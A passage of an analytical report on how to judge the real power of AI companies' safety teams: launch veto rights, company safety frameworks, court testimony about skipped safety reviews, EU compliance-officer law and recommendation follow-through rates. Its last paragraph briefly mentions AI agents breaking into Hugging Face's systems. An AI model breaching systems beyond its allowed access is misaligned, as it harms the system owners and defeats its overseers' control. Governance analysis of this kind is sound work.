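Unlike unused research, the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, is part of the company's daily work. Constantin reports that it adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the riskiest work, which is all that it covers. This 20 per cent is unrelated to the promise of 2023. If the system covered a tenth of OpenAI's computing, it would add 2 per cent to the company's total. That is a real cost, which OpenAI has said it won't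 pass on to customers. But a safety team may have no say in how the company spends that 2 per cent, and the system protects people only if somebody can stop the work when it raises an alarm.

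## Who can delay, change or stop a launch?

Companies usually write down an ethics or safety team's decision rights, meaning its formal powers over launches, so these are easier to check than most other signs of influence. But a written right may cover only a few launches, and people may ignore it when a deadline is close.

### From a notice to a veto

Suppose a company is about to launch a chatbot for teenagers, and its safety team has found that the chatbot gives dangerous advice about dieting. The table lists the rights the team might have, from weakest to strongest.

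| The team's right | What happens to its objection | Document that would prove the right |
|---|---|---|
| To know | The team hears about the launch and can complain | A notice dated well before the launch |
| To give advice | The product manager has to ask for the team's view before deciding | The request and the team's answer, both dated |
| To get a written reply | The product manager has to answer the objection and give reasons | The signed reply |
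| To approve | The launch needs the team's signature | The release procedure, and a log of signatures that matches the launches |
| To refuse, subject to appeal | The launch stops unless a named senior person reverses the refusal | The rule that names this person, and the record of appeals |
| To refuse finally | The launch stops, and no executive can restart it | A board resolution, a company charter or a law |

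Requiring a team's approval gives it less power than it seems to, because many procedures require a signature but have no rule for what happens if the team withholds it. If the team refuses to sign, the product manager will probably take the dispute to their shared boss, who may simply tell the team to sign. A right to refuse is stronger because it settles in advance who can reverse the team's decision.

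A team's influence also depends on which launches its rights cover. Suppose a company makes 50 launches a year, of which 5 are new models and 45 are updates. Its safety team can refuse the new models but not the updates, which it is only told about. The company can truthfully say the team has a veto, but that veto covers only 10 per cent of launches. If product staff decide what counts as an update, they could cut the share to 6 per cent by relabelling two of the new models.

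A safety team's influence also depends on what happens if a dispute is still open on launch day. An executive's delay in deciding helps the product team if the launch goes ahead unless somebody stops it, but helps the safety team if the launch must wait for approval.

### Who controls the head of the team

A head of safety may have the right to refuse a launch but report to a head of product who sets her pay, can dismiss her, and earns a bonus for launching on time. Each refusal then costs her boss money. Reporting to the chief executive would help, though chief executives want launches too. Reporting to a committee of outside directors would protect her better, provided the committee also has a say in her pay and dismissal.

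An organisation chart shows who the head of an ethics or safety team reports to. To find out who sets her pay and who can dismiss her, an outsider would need her contract, the rules for executive pay or the relevant committee's terms of reference. Companies rarely publish any of these.

A company can also require any senior person who overrules the team, by going ahead against its recorded advice, to write down their reasons and sign them. This won't stop a determined executive, but it might stop one who hasn't thought about the matter, and it lets the directors count how often the team is overruled. However, such a record could help somebody sue the company. Nick Clegg's written warning about understaffing at Meta became an exhibit in a state's lawsuit, so a cautious lawyer might advise colleagues to settle these disputes by phone to avoid creating a written record.

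### Who decides at four AI companies

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about a model's most dangerous capabilities and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leaders also appoint the group's members, so the group depends on the people it advises.

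The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has a much stronger right. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were dealt with. The company's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025 confirmed that the committee could halt a release, even of a model that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a computer science professor who sits on the board of the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI, but only observes meetings of the company's board. This makes the committee more independent than any internal team, but it relies on OpenAI's staff for information.

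The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company rewrote in 2026, gave the final decision jointly to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision and their evidence with the board and with a trust of outsiders that elects some of the directors. In October 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer. A co-founder can argue with the chief executive without much fear of dismissal, but he also has a large personal interest in the company's success, which a regulator or an outside director would not have.

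Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of 2025 requires a safety case, a written argument that the risks are acceptable, for any model that reaches a critical level of dangerous capability. The company can put the model on general release only after a suitable governance body finds the argument adequate. The framework lists three such bodies: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work.) Senior staff run the councils; the chief operating officer co-chairs the Responsibility and Safety Council. The framework doesn't specify which council prevails if they disagree, or whether Google's chief executive can overrule them.

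Microsoft requires its staff to report "sensitive uses" of AI to its Office of Responsible AI. These include systems that could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. After one such review, of a product that copies a person's voice called Custom Neural Voice, Microsoft limited which customers could use it and added technical checks that the speaker was taking part. A separate February 2025 framework for Microsoft's most capable models leaves the final decision to executive officers or their delegates.

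| Company | Who reviews or advises | Who decides | Who stands above the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Staff who test models and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust, which see the decision before launch |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the safety case | One or more councils | Not specified |
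| Microsoft (most capable models) | Staff who assess capabilities and safeguards | Executive officers or their delegates | Not specified |

The people who test a model cannot block its release on their own under any of these arrangements. Executives decide, though OpenAI's committee can stop them. The frameworks also deal mainly with very severe harms, so a fairness team that finds a face recognition product makes more mistakes with darker faces would have to use another procedure, and may only have the right to advise.

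### The safety board in Musk v. OpenAI

People do not always respect written rights. Some of the best evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk accused the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of abandoning their non-profit mission. Several witnesses discussed the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up jointly to review models before release.

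Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that Microsoft had used GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before this safety board had reviewed the model. The Indian news site Madhyamam gives more detail from an investigation by The New Yorker. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Microsoft first denied, then confirmed, that the test had involved GPT-4.

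An outsider could hardly have discovered this from Microsoft's public statements. Early in 2023 the company told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. That may well have been true, but Microsoft did not mention that a later test had used GPT-4 or that the safety board had not reviewed that test.

Campbell did not think this model posed much risk, but she thought a company should get used to following its safety procedures before its models become more powerful. Skipping the review of a fairly safe model may have done no harm. But if staff can skip a review whenever they expect a good result, the safety board will see only the launches that staff are already worried about and will miss the dangers that nobody expected.

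The other episode involves Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. According to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026), she testified in a recorded deposition that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, Murati answered "no". She had checked with Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer at the time, whose account did not match Altman's.

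The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, since McCauley testified that Altman had misled others about whether that model needed an internal safety review. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released it without one. Murati's answer supports the claim that Altman made a false statement, but does not by itself show that the model was released without a review. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reports that Molo put his version to David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side had hired as an expert. Schizer replied that, if Molo's account was accurate, a board of directors could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. The site also reports that OpenAI later called three experts to rebut Schizer's views on its governance.

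Murati discovered the discrepancy because she was senior enough to question the company's lawyers about what Altman, the chief executive, had told her. A junior tester would probably have taken his word for it. Both would have been protected by a rule that an exemption from review counts only if the lawyer who grants it sends it to the safety board in writing. That rule would not have stopped the test in India, because Microsoft already had the model and could run it without asking OpenAI. To stop the test, the safety board would have needed a contract with penalties, or technical control over the model.

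OpenAI's directors had a similar problem. They could dismiss the chief executive, and in November 2023 they did. Yet according to live coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI*, Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted for the dismissal, testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. The right to block a launch is useless to someone who doesn't know it is coming, so people who hold that right also need to be told about launches in advance. Toner also said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, which suggests that the board did not always examine models thoroughly even when it did review them.

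### OpenAI's response and the verdict

Throughout the trial, OpenAI dismissed Musk's allegations as sour grapes from a competitor, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk, but neither side is unscathed* (2026). One of its lawyers asked Campbell whether she had any idea how she had ended up in the courtroom, then withdrew the question after an objection (Field and Lopatto, 2026). When Molo asked Altman whether he always told the truth, Altman answered, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," Lopatto and Field reported. None of these replies addressed what had happened to the two reviews.

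On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had followed its safety procedures. OpenAI won, and Musk said he would appeal. The judge had not wanted the jury to consider AI's dangers in general, telling the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The verdict does not clear OpenAI of these accusations, which remain unproven even though people made them under oath.

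The evidence about India is the stronger of the two, because Microsoft admitted the main fact against its own interest. Murati's account is also fairly strong. She now runs a competing company, which gives her a motive to criticise Altman, but she risked prosecution if she lied. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she had wanted him to remain chief executive in 2023. Although Musk's side called Campbell, she testified that his company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*.

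But we can't tell from two episodes how often people bypassed the safety board. Musk's lawyers chose which stories to tell, and they had no reason to call witnesses about reviews that went smoothly. The testimony would fit a board that properly reviewed 20 of 22 releases (91 per cent) or one that reviewed only 2 of 4. Both episodes also happened before OpenAI adopted its *Preparedness Framework* and created the Safety and Security Committee, so they are better evidence of how such rights can fail than of how well OpenAI's present ones work.

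### Independence required by law

European law gives some employees protection that companies seldom offer voluntarily. Article 41 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union to have a compliance function, a group of staff who check that the company obeys the Act. Their duties include making sure that the company identifies serious risks to the public and takes reasonable measures against them. Article 38 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects data protection officers, who advise organisations on their use of personal data and monitor whether they follow the rules.

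| | Digital Services Act, Article 41 | GDPR, Article 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | The head reports directly to the management body | The officer reports directly to the highest level of management |
| Dismissal | The management body has to approve it first | An employer may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job |
| Independence | The function is separate from operations, and its head is an independent senior manager | Nobody may instruct the officer how to carry out these tasks |
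| Resources | "Sufficient authority, stature and resources" | The resources needed for the tasks, and access to data |
| Early involvement | No deadline for product reviews | "Properly and in a timely manner" |
| Power to stop a launch | None | None |

Both articles protect the person who gives the advice and make sure it can reach the people at the top, but neither gives anyone a veto. Neither specifies who should set that person's pay, but official guidance on the GDPR treats a delayed promotion or the loss of a benefit as a possible penalty. The guidance also recommends that organisations record their reasons for not following the officer's advice, which is close to a written reply or a record of overrules.

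Under Article 41, a head of product who is tired of objections cannot remove the head of compliance alone, but the management body can, and it might be tired of them too. Article 38 forbids dismissing a data protection officer for doing the job, whoever makes the decision, but it does not forbid dismissal for other reasons. In the Leistritz case, a German company had dismissed its data protection officer during a reorganisation because it planned to outsource the work. German law allowed such a dismissal only for a serious reason. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice decided that national law could be stricter than the GDPR in this way, as long as it did not undermine the GDPR's aims. Since companies often reorganise their ethics and safety teams, a rule that forbids only dismissal for objecting would leave a large gap in protection.

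Independence also requires that the adviser has no conflicting job. In 2020 the Belgian data protection authority fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its data protection officer also ran the departments for compliance, risk management and audit. He would have had to judge decisions he was responsible for. The same conflict could arise if an AI company's safety officer also runs research.

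Companies may not follow such rules. In January 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, reported on a survey with more than 17,000 replies from organisations and their officers. The survey found that some officers lacked resources, had conflicting duties or did not report to top management. This is better evidence than a few anecdotes, but respondents were describing their own organisations to their regulators and had reason to make them look good.

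The Digital Services Act also requires each large platform to pay for an independent audit every year, which covers its compliance with Article 41 and its other duties. Platforms published their first audit reports in late 2024. An auditor can establish fairly easily whom the head of compliance reports to and who would have to approve a dismissal. Judging whether that person has sufficient authority is much harder, because the Act sets no measure of it. If the head of compliance sent the management body 12 warnings in a year, and it discussed and rejected every one, the reporting line would be working as Article 41 requires even though the warnings had changed nothing. A favourable audit opinion is therefore good evidence that the head of compliance can reach the management body, but only weak evidence that they influence its decisions.

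### Advice or a veto?

The main argument for limiting a team to advice is that product staff will trust it. They are more willing to show a rough design to a colleague who can't block it, and a rough design is easy to change. If the team has a veto, they may wait until the product is finished, describe it as favourably as they can, or call it an update so that it escapes review. A veto can also encourage them to stop thinking about harm, because they assume the safety team will catch anything serious. Many of the product managers Smith and colleagues interviewed already left judgements about harm to somebody else.

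The argument for a veto is that advice tends to fail when it matters most. A company that has promised investors a new model by June will listen to objections about its wording, but perhaps not to a request to wait until September. A veto also makes objecting part of someone's job, whereas ethics staff elsewhere feared for their careers when they objected. And because teams can change their plans when they expect a launch to be refused, a veto can have an effect without being used, which makes an unused veto hard to interpret.

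Which argument is right depends on how much early access a team loses by having a veto. Suppose two companies each plan ten products with a serious fault. At the first, the team can only advise, and product staff show it every design. The staff repair six of the products but would have noticed two of those faults without the team, so the team has made a difference to four. At the second, the team has a veto, and wary product staff show it each product only a week before launch. The team blocks three products that would otherwise have launched.

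| | Products changed because of the team | People harmed by each if unchanged | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 people |
| Veto | 3 | 10,000 | 30,000 people |

The advisers influenced more products, but the team with a veto prevented more harm, because in this example it stopped the most dangerous ones. If the products had all been equally dangerous, the advisers would have done better. We don't have good data on how much early access a team loses by having a veto, and it probably varies a lot between companies.

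A company can avoid part of this choice by giving the two jobs to different people. Safety specialists can advise product teams from the design stage without any power to refuse, while a separate group that reports to outside directors decides whether the most dangerous products can launch. Product staff may still worry that the advisers will pass on what they hear, so the company would have to settle which findings the advisers must report. For ordinary products, giving advisers the right to a written reply to their objections seems a good compromise. A reply takes a product manager perhaps an hour, leaves the decision with the product team, and ensures that someone will notice if an objection is ignored. This right is too weak for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the harm could be irreversible. Somebody outside the product team needs the power to refuse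 such a launch, and needs to hear about it early enough to use that power.

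## What happens to the team's recommendations?

A team's formal powers matter only if they change what the company does. The most direct evidence that they do is a record of what the team advised and what the company did next. Meta and the US government publish such records, though only for advice from outside bodies.

### A record of one recommendation

Suppose a safety team finds that a chatbot for teenagers encourages some users to fast. A complete record would answer six questions.

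| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What did the team advise? | Do not launch until fewer than 1 in 1,000 test conversations encourage fasting |
| How serious is the harm? | High: it could injure users, and the repair would delay the launch |
| Who answered? | The head of product, on 4 March |
| What did she decide, and why? | To add a filter and launch on time, because a competitor is about to launch |
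| When did the company finish the work? | 20 March |
| Who checked it? | A tester from outside the product team, on 2 April, who found that 6 in 1,000 conversations still encouraged fasting |

Without the last entry, the company could count this as advice it had followed. The team should also rate how serious the harm is before anyone responds to the recommendation, because a manager who has refused it has a reason to call the harm minor.

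The advice in this example states how to tell whether it has been followed. Meta's Oversight Board, the outside body that rules on disputed posts and gives Meta non-binding advice, learned from experience to do the same. In 2021 it asked Meta to report on how the company had enforced all its content rules during the pandemic. Meta's reply covered only its efforts against COVID-19 misinformation. *Burden of Proof*, an account by the Board's own staff (Shiffman, Miller and colleagues), partly blames the recommendation, which made several requests at once and set no standard for success. The Board now asks for one change at a time and states what would count as making it.

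A test of whether a company has carried out a recommendation helps only if somebody applies it. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to study posts, and offered them its Content Library instead. The Oversight Board asked Meta to give CrowdTangle's former users access to the Library within three weeks of applying. The Board would consider this done when Meta supplied a list of those users and showed that at least 75 per cent had got access in time. Meta marked the recommendation "complete" in its report on the second half of 2025. It described a new application portal, but did not say what percentage of the former users had got access in time, and declined to share the list for privacy reasons.

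### Calculating the rates

An outsider with enough of these records could calculate four figures.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Follow-through rate | Recommendations carried out and checked ÷ all recommendations |
| Severity-weighted rate | The same, after multiplying each recommendation by a weight for the seriousness of the harm |
| Median time to completion | Days until the company has finished half of all recommendations |
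| Overrule rate | Recommendations that a senior person decided to go ahead against ÷ all recommendations |

Suppose a team makes 100 recommendations in a year. Ninety are minor, such as rewording a warning, and ten would alter a launch.

| Recommendations | Made | Carried out | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 90 | 85 | 94% |
| Would alter a launch | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| All | 100 | 86 | 86% |

A company that follows 85 of its safety team's 90 minor recommendations, but only 1 of the 10 that would alter a launch, can truthfully report that it follows 86 per cent of the team's advice. Weighting recommendations by severity gives the rejected ones more influence on the rate, but the result depends on the weights. If a recommendation that would alter a launch counts ten times as much as a minor one, the rate is (85 + 10) ÷ (90 + 100), or 50 per cent. If it counts a hundred times as much, the rate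 is 17 per cent. Nobody can prove which weight is right, so it is better to publish a separate rate for each level of severity and let readers choose their own weights.

The median time to carry out a recommendation can mislead if it leaves out unfinished ones. Suppose a company finishes five of eleven recommendations after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 days, and the other six are still open after a year. The median is 30 days for the finished ones but more than a year for all eleven.

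The overrule rate has a similar gap, because it leaves out recommendations that executives never answer. Suppose the company carried out only one of the ten launch-altering recommendations. Executives formally rejected six and never answered the other three before the products launched. The overrule rate is then 60 per cent, but the company went ahead against the team's advice 90 per cent of the time. A company should therefore count unanswered recommendations too, as it should with requests for resources.

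### Meta's 19, 34 or 77 per cent

The Oversight Board is outside Meta, but Meta pays for it through a trust and has committed funds to keep it running through 2028, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). Since 2021 the Board has sorted Meta's responses to its recommendations by how much proof there is that the company did what it promised. The Board had made 317 recommendations by 18 August 2025, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

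| Status | Number |
|---|---|
| Carried out, with published proof | 60 |
| Partly carried out, with published proof | 47 |
| In progress | 89 |
| Meta reports that it has done this or already does it, without published proof | 47 |
| Declined, including after a feasibility study | 46 |
| Omitted or reframed | 26 |

(These add up to 315. The report doesn't account for the other two.)

The share of recommendations that Meta has implemented depends on which of the Board's categories are counted. Meta had demonstrably carried out 19 per cent of the recommendations in full, and 34 per cent in full or in part. Adding work that Meta reported without proof brings the share to 49 per cent, and adding work in progress brings it to 77 per cent. The Board's headline figure was 74 per cent, which it described as covering work that was finished, in progress or already part of what Meta does. *From Bold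 Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's later review of its first five years, dropped that qualification and stated that Meta "has implemented 75%" of the recommendations. That is hard to reconcile with the Board's table from a few months earlier.

Meta reports a still higher figure in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), where it says it has committed to implementing 80 per cent of 326 recommendations, or to exploring whether it can. Exploring can take a long time. After Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025, the Board advised it to remove the word "transgenderism" from them. Meta replied that June that it was assessing feasibility. A year later, *Oversight Board recommendations*, Meta's public table of its responses, still listed this as its latest action. Deleting a word is technically easy, so the obstacle is more likely to be disagreement than engineering.

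In December 2023, Shiffman and colleagues could confirm full or partial implementation of 27 per cent of recommendations, and Meta said without proof that it had done another 19 per cent. By August 2025, the confirmed share had risen to 34 per cent and the unproven share had fallen to 15 per cent. But changes to Meta's written policies are easier to verify than changes to enforcement, because anybody can read the policies, while the Board usually needs Meta's internal data to check enforcement. About half of the changes that Shiffman and colleagues had verified were to policies, and changes to enforcement made up nearly half of the work in progress. A company could therefore get a good verified rate by rewriting its rules while its moderators carried on as before, which is the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described.

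Even verified work may not be a sign of influence. In the case about Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook, the Board asked Meta to publish the number of accounts it restricts in each country. Meta marked this complete because such figures now appear in its reports under the EU's Digital Services Act. Those reports cover only EU countries, and the Act requires them, so Meta would presumably have published them anyway. Recommendations marked "Work Meta already does" fail Dahl's test even more clearly, because they changed nothing if the label is accurate.

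Showing that a change had the intended effect is harder still. On the Board's advice, Meta stopped automatically removing posts that called people on its list of dangerous individuals "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". The Board's data team then found that, among posts with over 50,000 views, the daily number containing the word had risen by 19.5 per cent. The new rule probably contributed, but the team compared two periods of several months, and events in the Middle East could also have changed how often people used the word.

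### A deadline for every recommendation

The Board's figures mix advice that Meta has had for four years with advice it received a few weeks ago. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, avoids this problem by checking every recommendation after the same amount of time. It used to calculate the share that agencies had carried out after four years, but since fiscal 2025 it has used five. GAO's *Performance* page gives a rate of 78 per cent for fiscal 2026, just short of the target of 80. The rate rose from 70 to 77 per cent in the year of the switch, and the extra year may explain some of that rise.

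A fixed period helps because recent recommendations can lower the completion rate even when the company follows all the advice. If a team makes 50 recommendations a year and the company takes exactly two years to carry out each one, it will have completed 150 of 250, or 60 per cent, after five years. If the team then stops making recommendations, the rate rises to 100 per cent within two years. With a fixed period of two years, which leaves out newer recommendations, the rate would be 100 per cent throughout.

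Five years would be far too long for an AI company, whose model may be obsolete by then. The natural deadline for advice about a launch is the launch itself, and the record should show whether the company finished the recommended work before or after it.

GAO also counts full and partial work separately. Its reports on duplicated government programmes had produced 2,148 proposals by March 2026. According to GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* (2026), Congress and the agencies had fully addressed 1,538 of these and partly addressed 124, so the rate is 72 per cent, or 77 per cent if partial work counts. The choice matters much more for Meta's Oversight Board, where including partial work raises the rate from 19 to 34 per cent.

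GAO marks its most important recommendations as priorities, which gives a rough measure of severity. The website Legis1 contrasts the government-wide rate of 77 per cent with NASA, which had made no progress in a year on four priority recommendations on issues such as cybersecurity and the cost of its Moon programme. This resembles the invented team with rates of 86 and 10 per cent, but the comparison is not quite fair, because a list of open recommendations leaves out those NASA has already dealt with and so can't provide a success rate.

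The General Services Administration, which manages federal property, is a better example because its starting point is known. It had eight priority recommendations in May 2025. Legis1 reports that the agency has since carried out two, while GAO has removed the priority label from one and added six others. The agency has carried out 25 per cent of the original eight, or 29 per cent if the relabelled one no longer counts. A company that can relabel its team's recommendations could improve its rate in the same way, so the record should keep each recommendation's original grade.

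### What Microsoft counts

According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company's internal Office of Responsible AI handled more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features from July 2025 to June 2026. That is about ten generative AI reviews every working day.

These numbers show that the review process reaches many products. This is useful to know because some ethics teams elsewhere are unknown to the product managers they are supposed to advise. But the numbers don't show whether a review ever changed a product.

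Microsoft could probably publish better figures without much extra work. It has said that its sensitive-use reviews end in requirements, which often go beyond its general AI rules. It could report how many of the 450 reviews produced such requirements, how many products met them before launch, and how many teams withdrew a product or appealed.

| Body | Position | Main figure |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board | Outside Meta, which funds it | Recommendations sorted by proof of implementation |
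| GAO | Outside the agencies it audits | Share of recommendations carried out within five years |
| Office of Responsible AI | Inside Microsoft | Number of reviews |

The rates for the two outside bodies are a poor target for an internal team. Meta has to answer the Oversight Board publicly within 60 days, and federal agencies know that Congress, which controls their budgets, reads GAO's reports. An internal team usually has no such audience. But it can talk to an engineer while a design is still easy to change, and its best advice may be given in a short conversation that nobody records.

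### Advice accepted and advice refused

Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes how the product team for Smart Impression, a tool that drafts summaries of patients' scans for radiologists, followed internal advice. The reviewers were concerned that a draft might not match the radiologist's findings, and the Sensitive Uses team issued requirements. To meet them, the product team kept the feature off until a radiologist asks for it, and made it impossible to file a draft in the patient's record without the radiologist's approval.

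The advice was specific and the product reflects it, so this is decent evidence of influence. But Microsoft chose and reported the example itself, and doesn't describe the design before the review. Hospitals might have refused to buy a tool that filed unchecked summaries, in which case the product team would have needed the approval step anyway. An early design document without that step would make the evidence much stronger.

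Companies have little reason to publicise the internal advice they reject. The clearest refusal by a named company came out in court. Meta had turned down Nick Clegg's request for more child-safety staff on the grounds that staffing was "constrained". The best example of rejected advice about a product is in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, where a product team refused to restrict a generative AI feature because it considered the feature a selling point.

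Refusals of outside advice are easier to find. The Oversight Board recommended that Meta write a separate set of rules for AI-generated content, covering labels, records of where content came from, and users' duty to disclose their use of AI. On 8 May 2026 Meta replied that it would take no further action. Meta uses "no further action" both for advice it considers unworkable and for advice it disagrees with, and its table doesn't show which applied here. A useful record would give the reason, so that the Board would know whether to offer a more practical proposal or argue against Meta's objection.

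Meta answered six other recommendations on the same day. It agreed to carry out three in part, promised to study two, and said it was already doing the sixth. Meta accepted none of the seven recommendations in full, but it would score five out of seven, or 71 per cent, by the method behind its 80 per cent figure.

### Advice that never reaches the record

All these rates count only formal advice, but a team may stop asking for launch delays if it learns that managers always refuse them. The table shows an invented team that makes 60 recommendations a year.

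| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Minor recommendations carried out | 36 of 40 | 50 of 55 |
| Serious recommendations carried out | 6 of 20 | 2 of 5 |
| Overall rate | 70% | 87% |
| Rate for serious recommendations | 30% | 40% |

Both rates go up, and so would a severity-weighted one, but the company makes only two serious changes in the second year, down from six. Publishing the numbers behind the rates would show the drop but not the reason for it. The team may have had less to object to because the products became safer.

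Teams can also soften their advice before anyone records it. Suppose a tester writes that the company should delay launching a chatbot until it stops encouraging teenagers to fast. Her manager expects a refusal, so he suggests monitoring conversations about dieting after the launch instead. The head of product agrees, and the company records the recommendation as accepted.

Comparing drafts with final versions would show whether a team weakens its recommendations before submitting them. If 20 drafts call for a delay, 5 still do in their final form, and the company accepts 4 of those, then it has accepted 80 per cent of the delays in the final advice but only 20 per cent of those the team first thought necessary. Some changes are justified, since an engineer may point out an error in the test or find a repair that makes the delay unnecessary. Somebody independent should therefore read a sample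 and judge why the wording changed. The comparison fails if staff keep their real opinions out of writing.

The most important decisions may not go through the process. In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, ended the company's US fact-checking programme and relaxed its content rules. According to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025), Zuckerberg said that earlier efforts had led to "too many mistakes and too much censorship", but the company gave no examples or error rates. In April the Oversight Board published 17 recommendations about the overhaul. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* (2025) reports that the Board called the decision on fact-checking hasty and asked Meta to study the replacement more closely. Meta could raise its follow-through rate by following all 17 recommendations, even though it made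 the main decision months before the Board gave its advice.

### When a team refuses nothing

A safety team with the power to refuse launches might review 200 in a year and refuse none. Product staff may respect the team so much that they fix every serious fault before the review. Or the team may approve everything because it expects an executive to reverse any refusal. The record would look the same in both cases, but other evidence would distinguish them.

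| Evidence | If product staff anticipate objections | If the team has given up |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts of the team's advice | Few serious objections at any stage | Serious objections that disappear from the final version |
| Changes before review | Product staff drop risky features and can explain why | Few changes, or changes made for other reasons |
| Thorough review of random launches | Few serious faults | Serious faults that the team let through |
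| Anonymous survey | Product staff can name something they changed because of the team | Team members admit to holding back objections |

Changes to a design before review are the most direct sign that engineers anticipate the safety team's recommendations. Engineers usually keep a dated history of a design, and a company could ask them to note why they dropped a feature. Their reasons won't be perfectly reliable, because crediting the safety team is easy and may please the reviewers, but a note written that day is still better than an engineer's memory a year later.

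A survey should ask about particular events, such as "Did you withhold or soften a recommendation this year because you expected a refusal?", rather than whether staff feel listened to. It should also ask product staff whether they changed any designs because they expected an objection. To keep the answers anonymous, an outside organisation should collect them and combine the results of several small teams.

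Independent testers should choose the launches for thorough review at random, because product staff would offer the ones they are proud of. If the testers examine 20 of the 200 launches and find serious faults in 5, then roughly a quarter of the 200 probably have such faults, and the team's perfect record looks much worse. Finding none would be reassuring but not conclusive, because even if 20 of the 200 launches had a serious fault, a random sample of 20 would miss all of them about 11 per cent of the time.

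A company can also use random selection to measure influence itself. It could randomly assign 100 of its ordinary launches to a thorough review by the safety team and another 100 to the usual short one. If product staff make a substantial safety change to 40 products in the first group and 25 in the second, the thorough review raised the share of products changed by an estimated 15 percentage points. With groups of this size, the true difference could be anywhere from about 2 to 28 points, so the company would have to repeat the experiment to get a precise figure. It should leave its most dangerous products out of the experiment and review all of them thoroughly.

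This comes closer to Dahl's subtraction than any follow-through rate does, because the second group shows what happens without the thorough review. It would still underestimate the team's total influence, because staff in both groups know the team exists and may have dropped their riskiest ideas before the company assigned anyone to a group. Only the design histories and the survey could reveal those dropped ideas.

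## What do dismissals, departures and disbanded teams show?

A follow-through rate covers only advice people dare to give. Ethics staff have told interviewers that they feared for their careers when they objected. Colleagues look at what happens to people who object to judge whether that fear is justified.

Suppose 200 people work on safety at a company, and each raises two serious objections a year. The company dismisses three of them, and their colleagues believe they were dismissed for objecting. If half of those colleagues then raise one objection a year instead of two, the company loses nearly 100 objections a year, besides the six that the dismissed staff would have raised. So even a company with a good reason for dismissing a safety researcher loses advice if it can't convince the researcher's colleagues that this was the reason.

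### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of how its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases and coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up.

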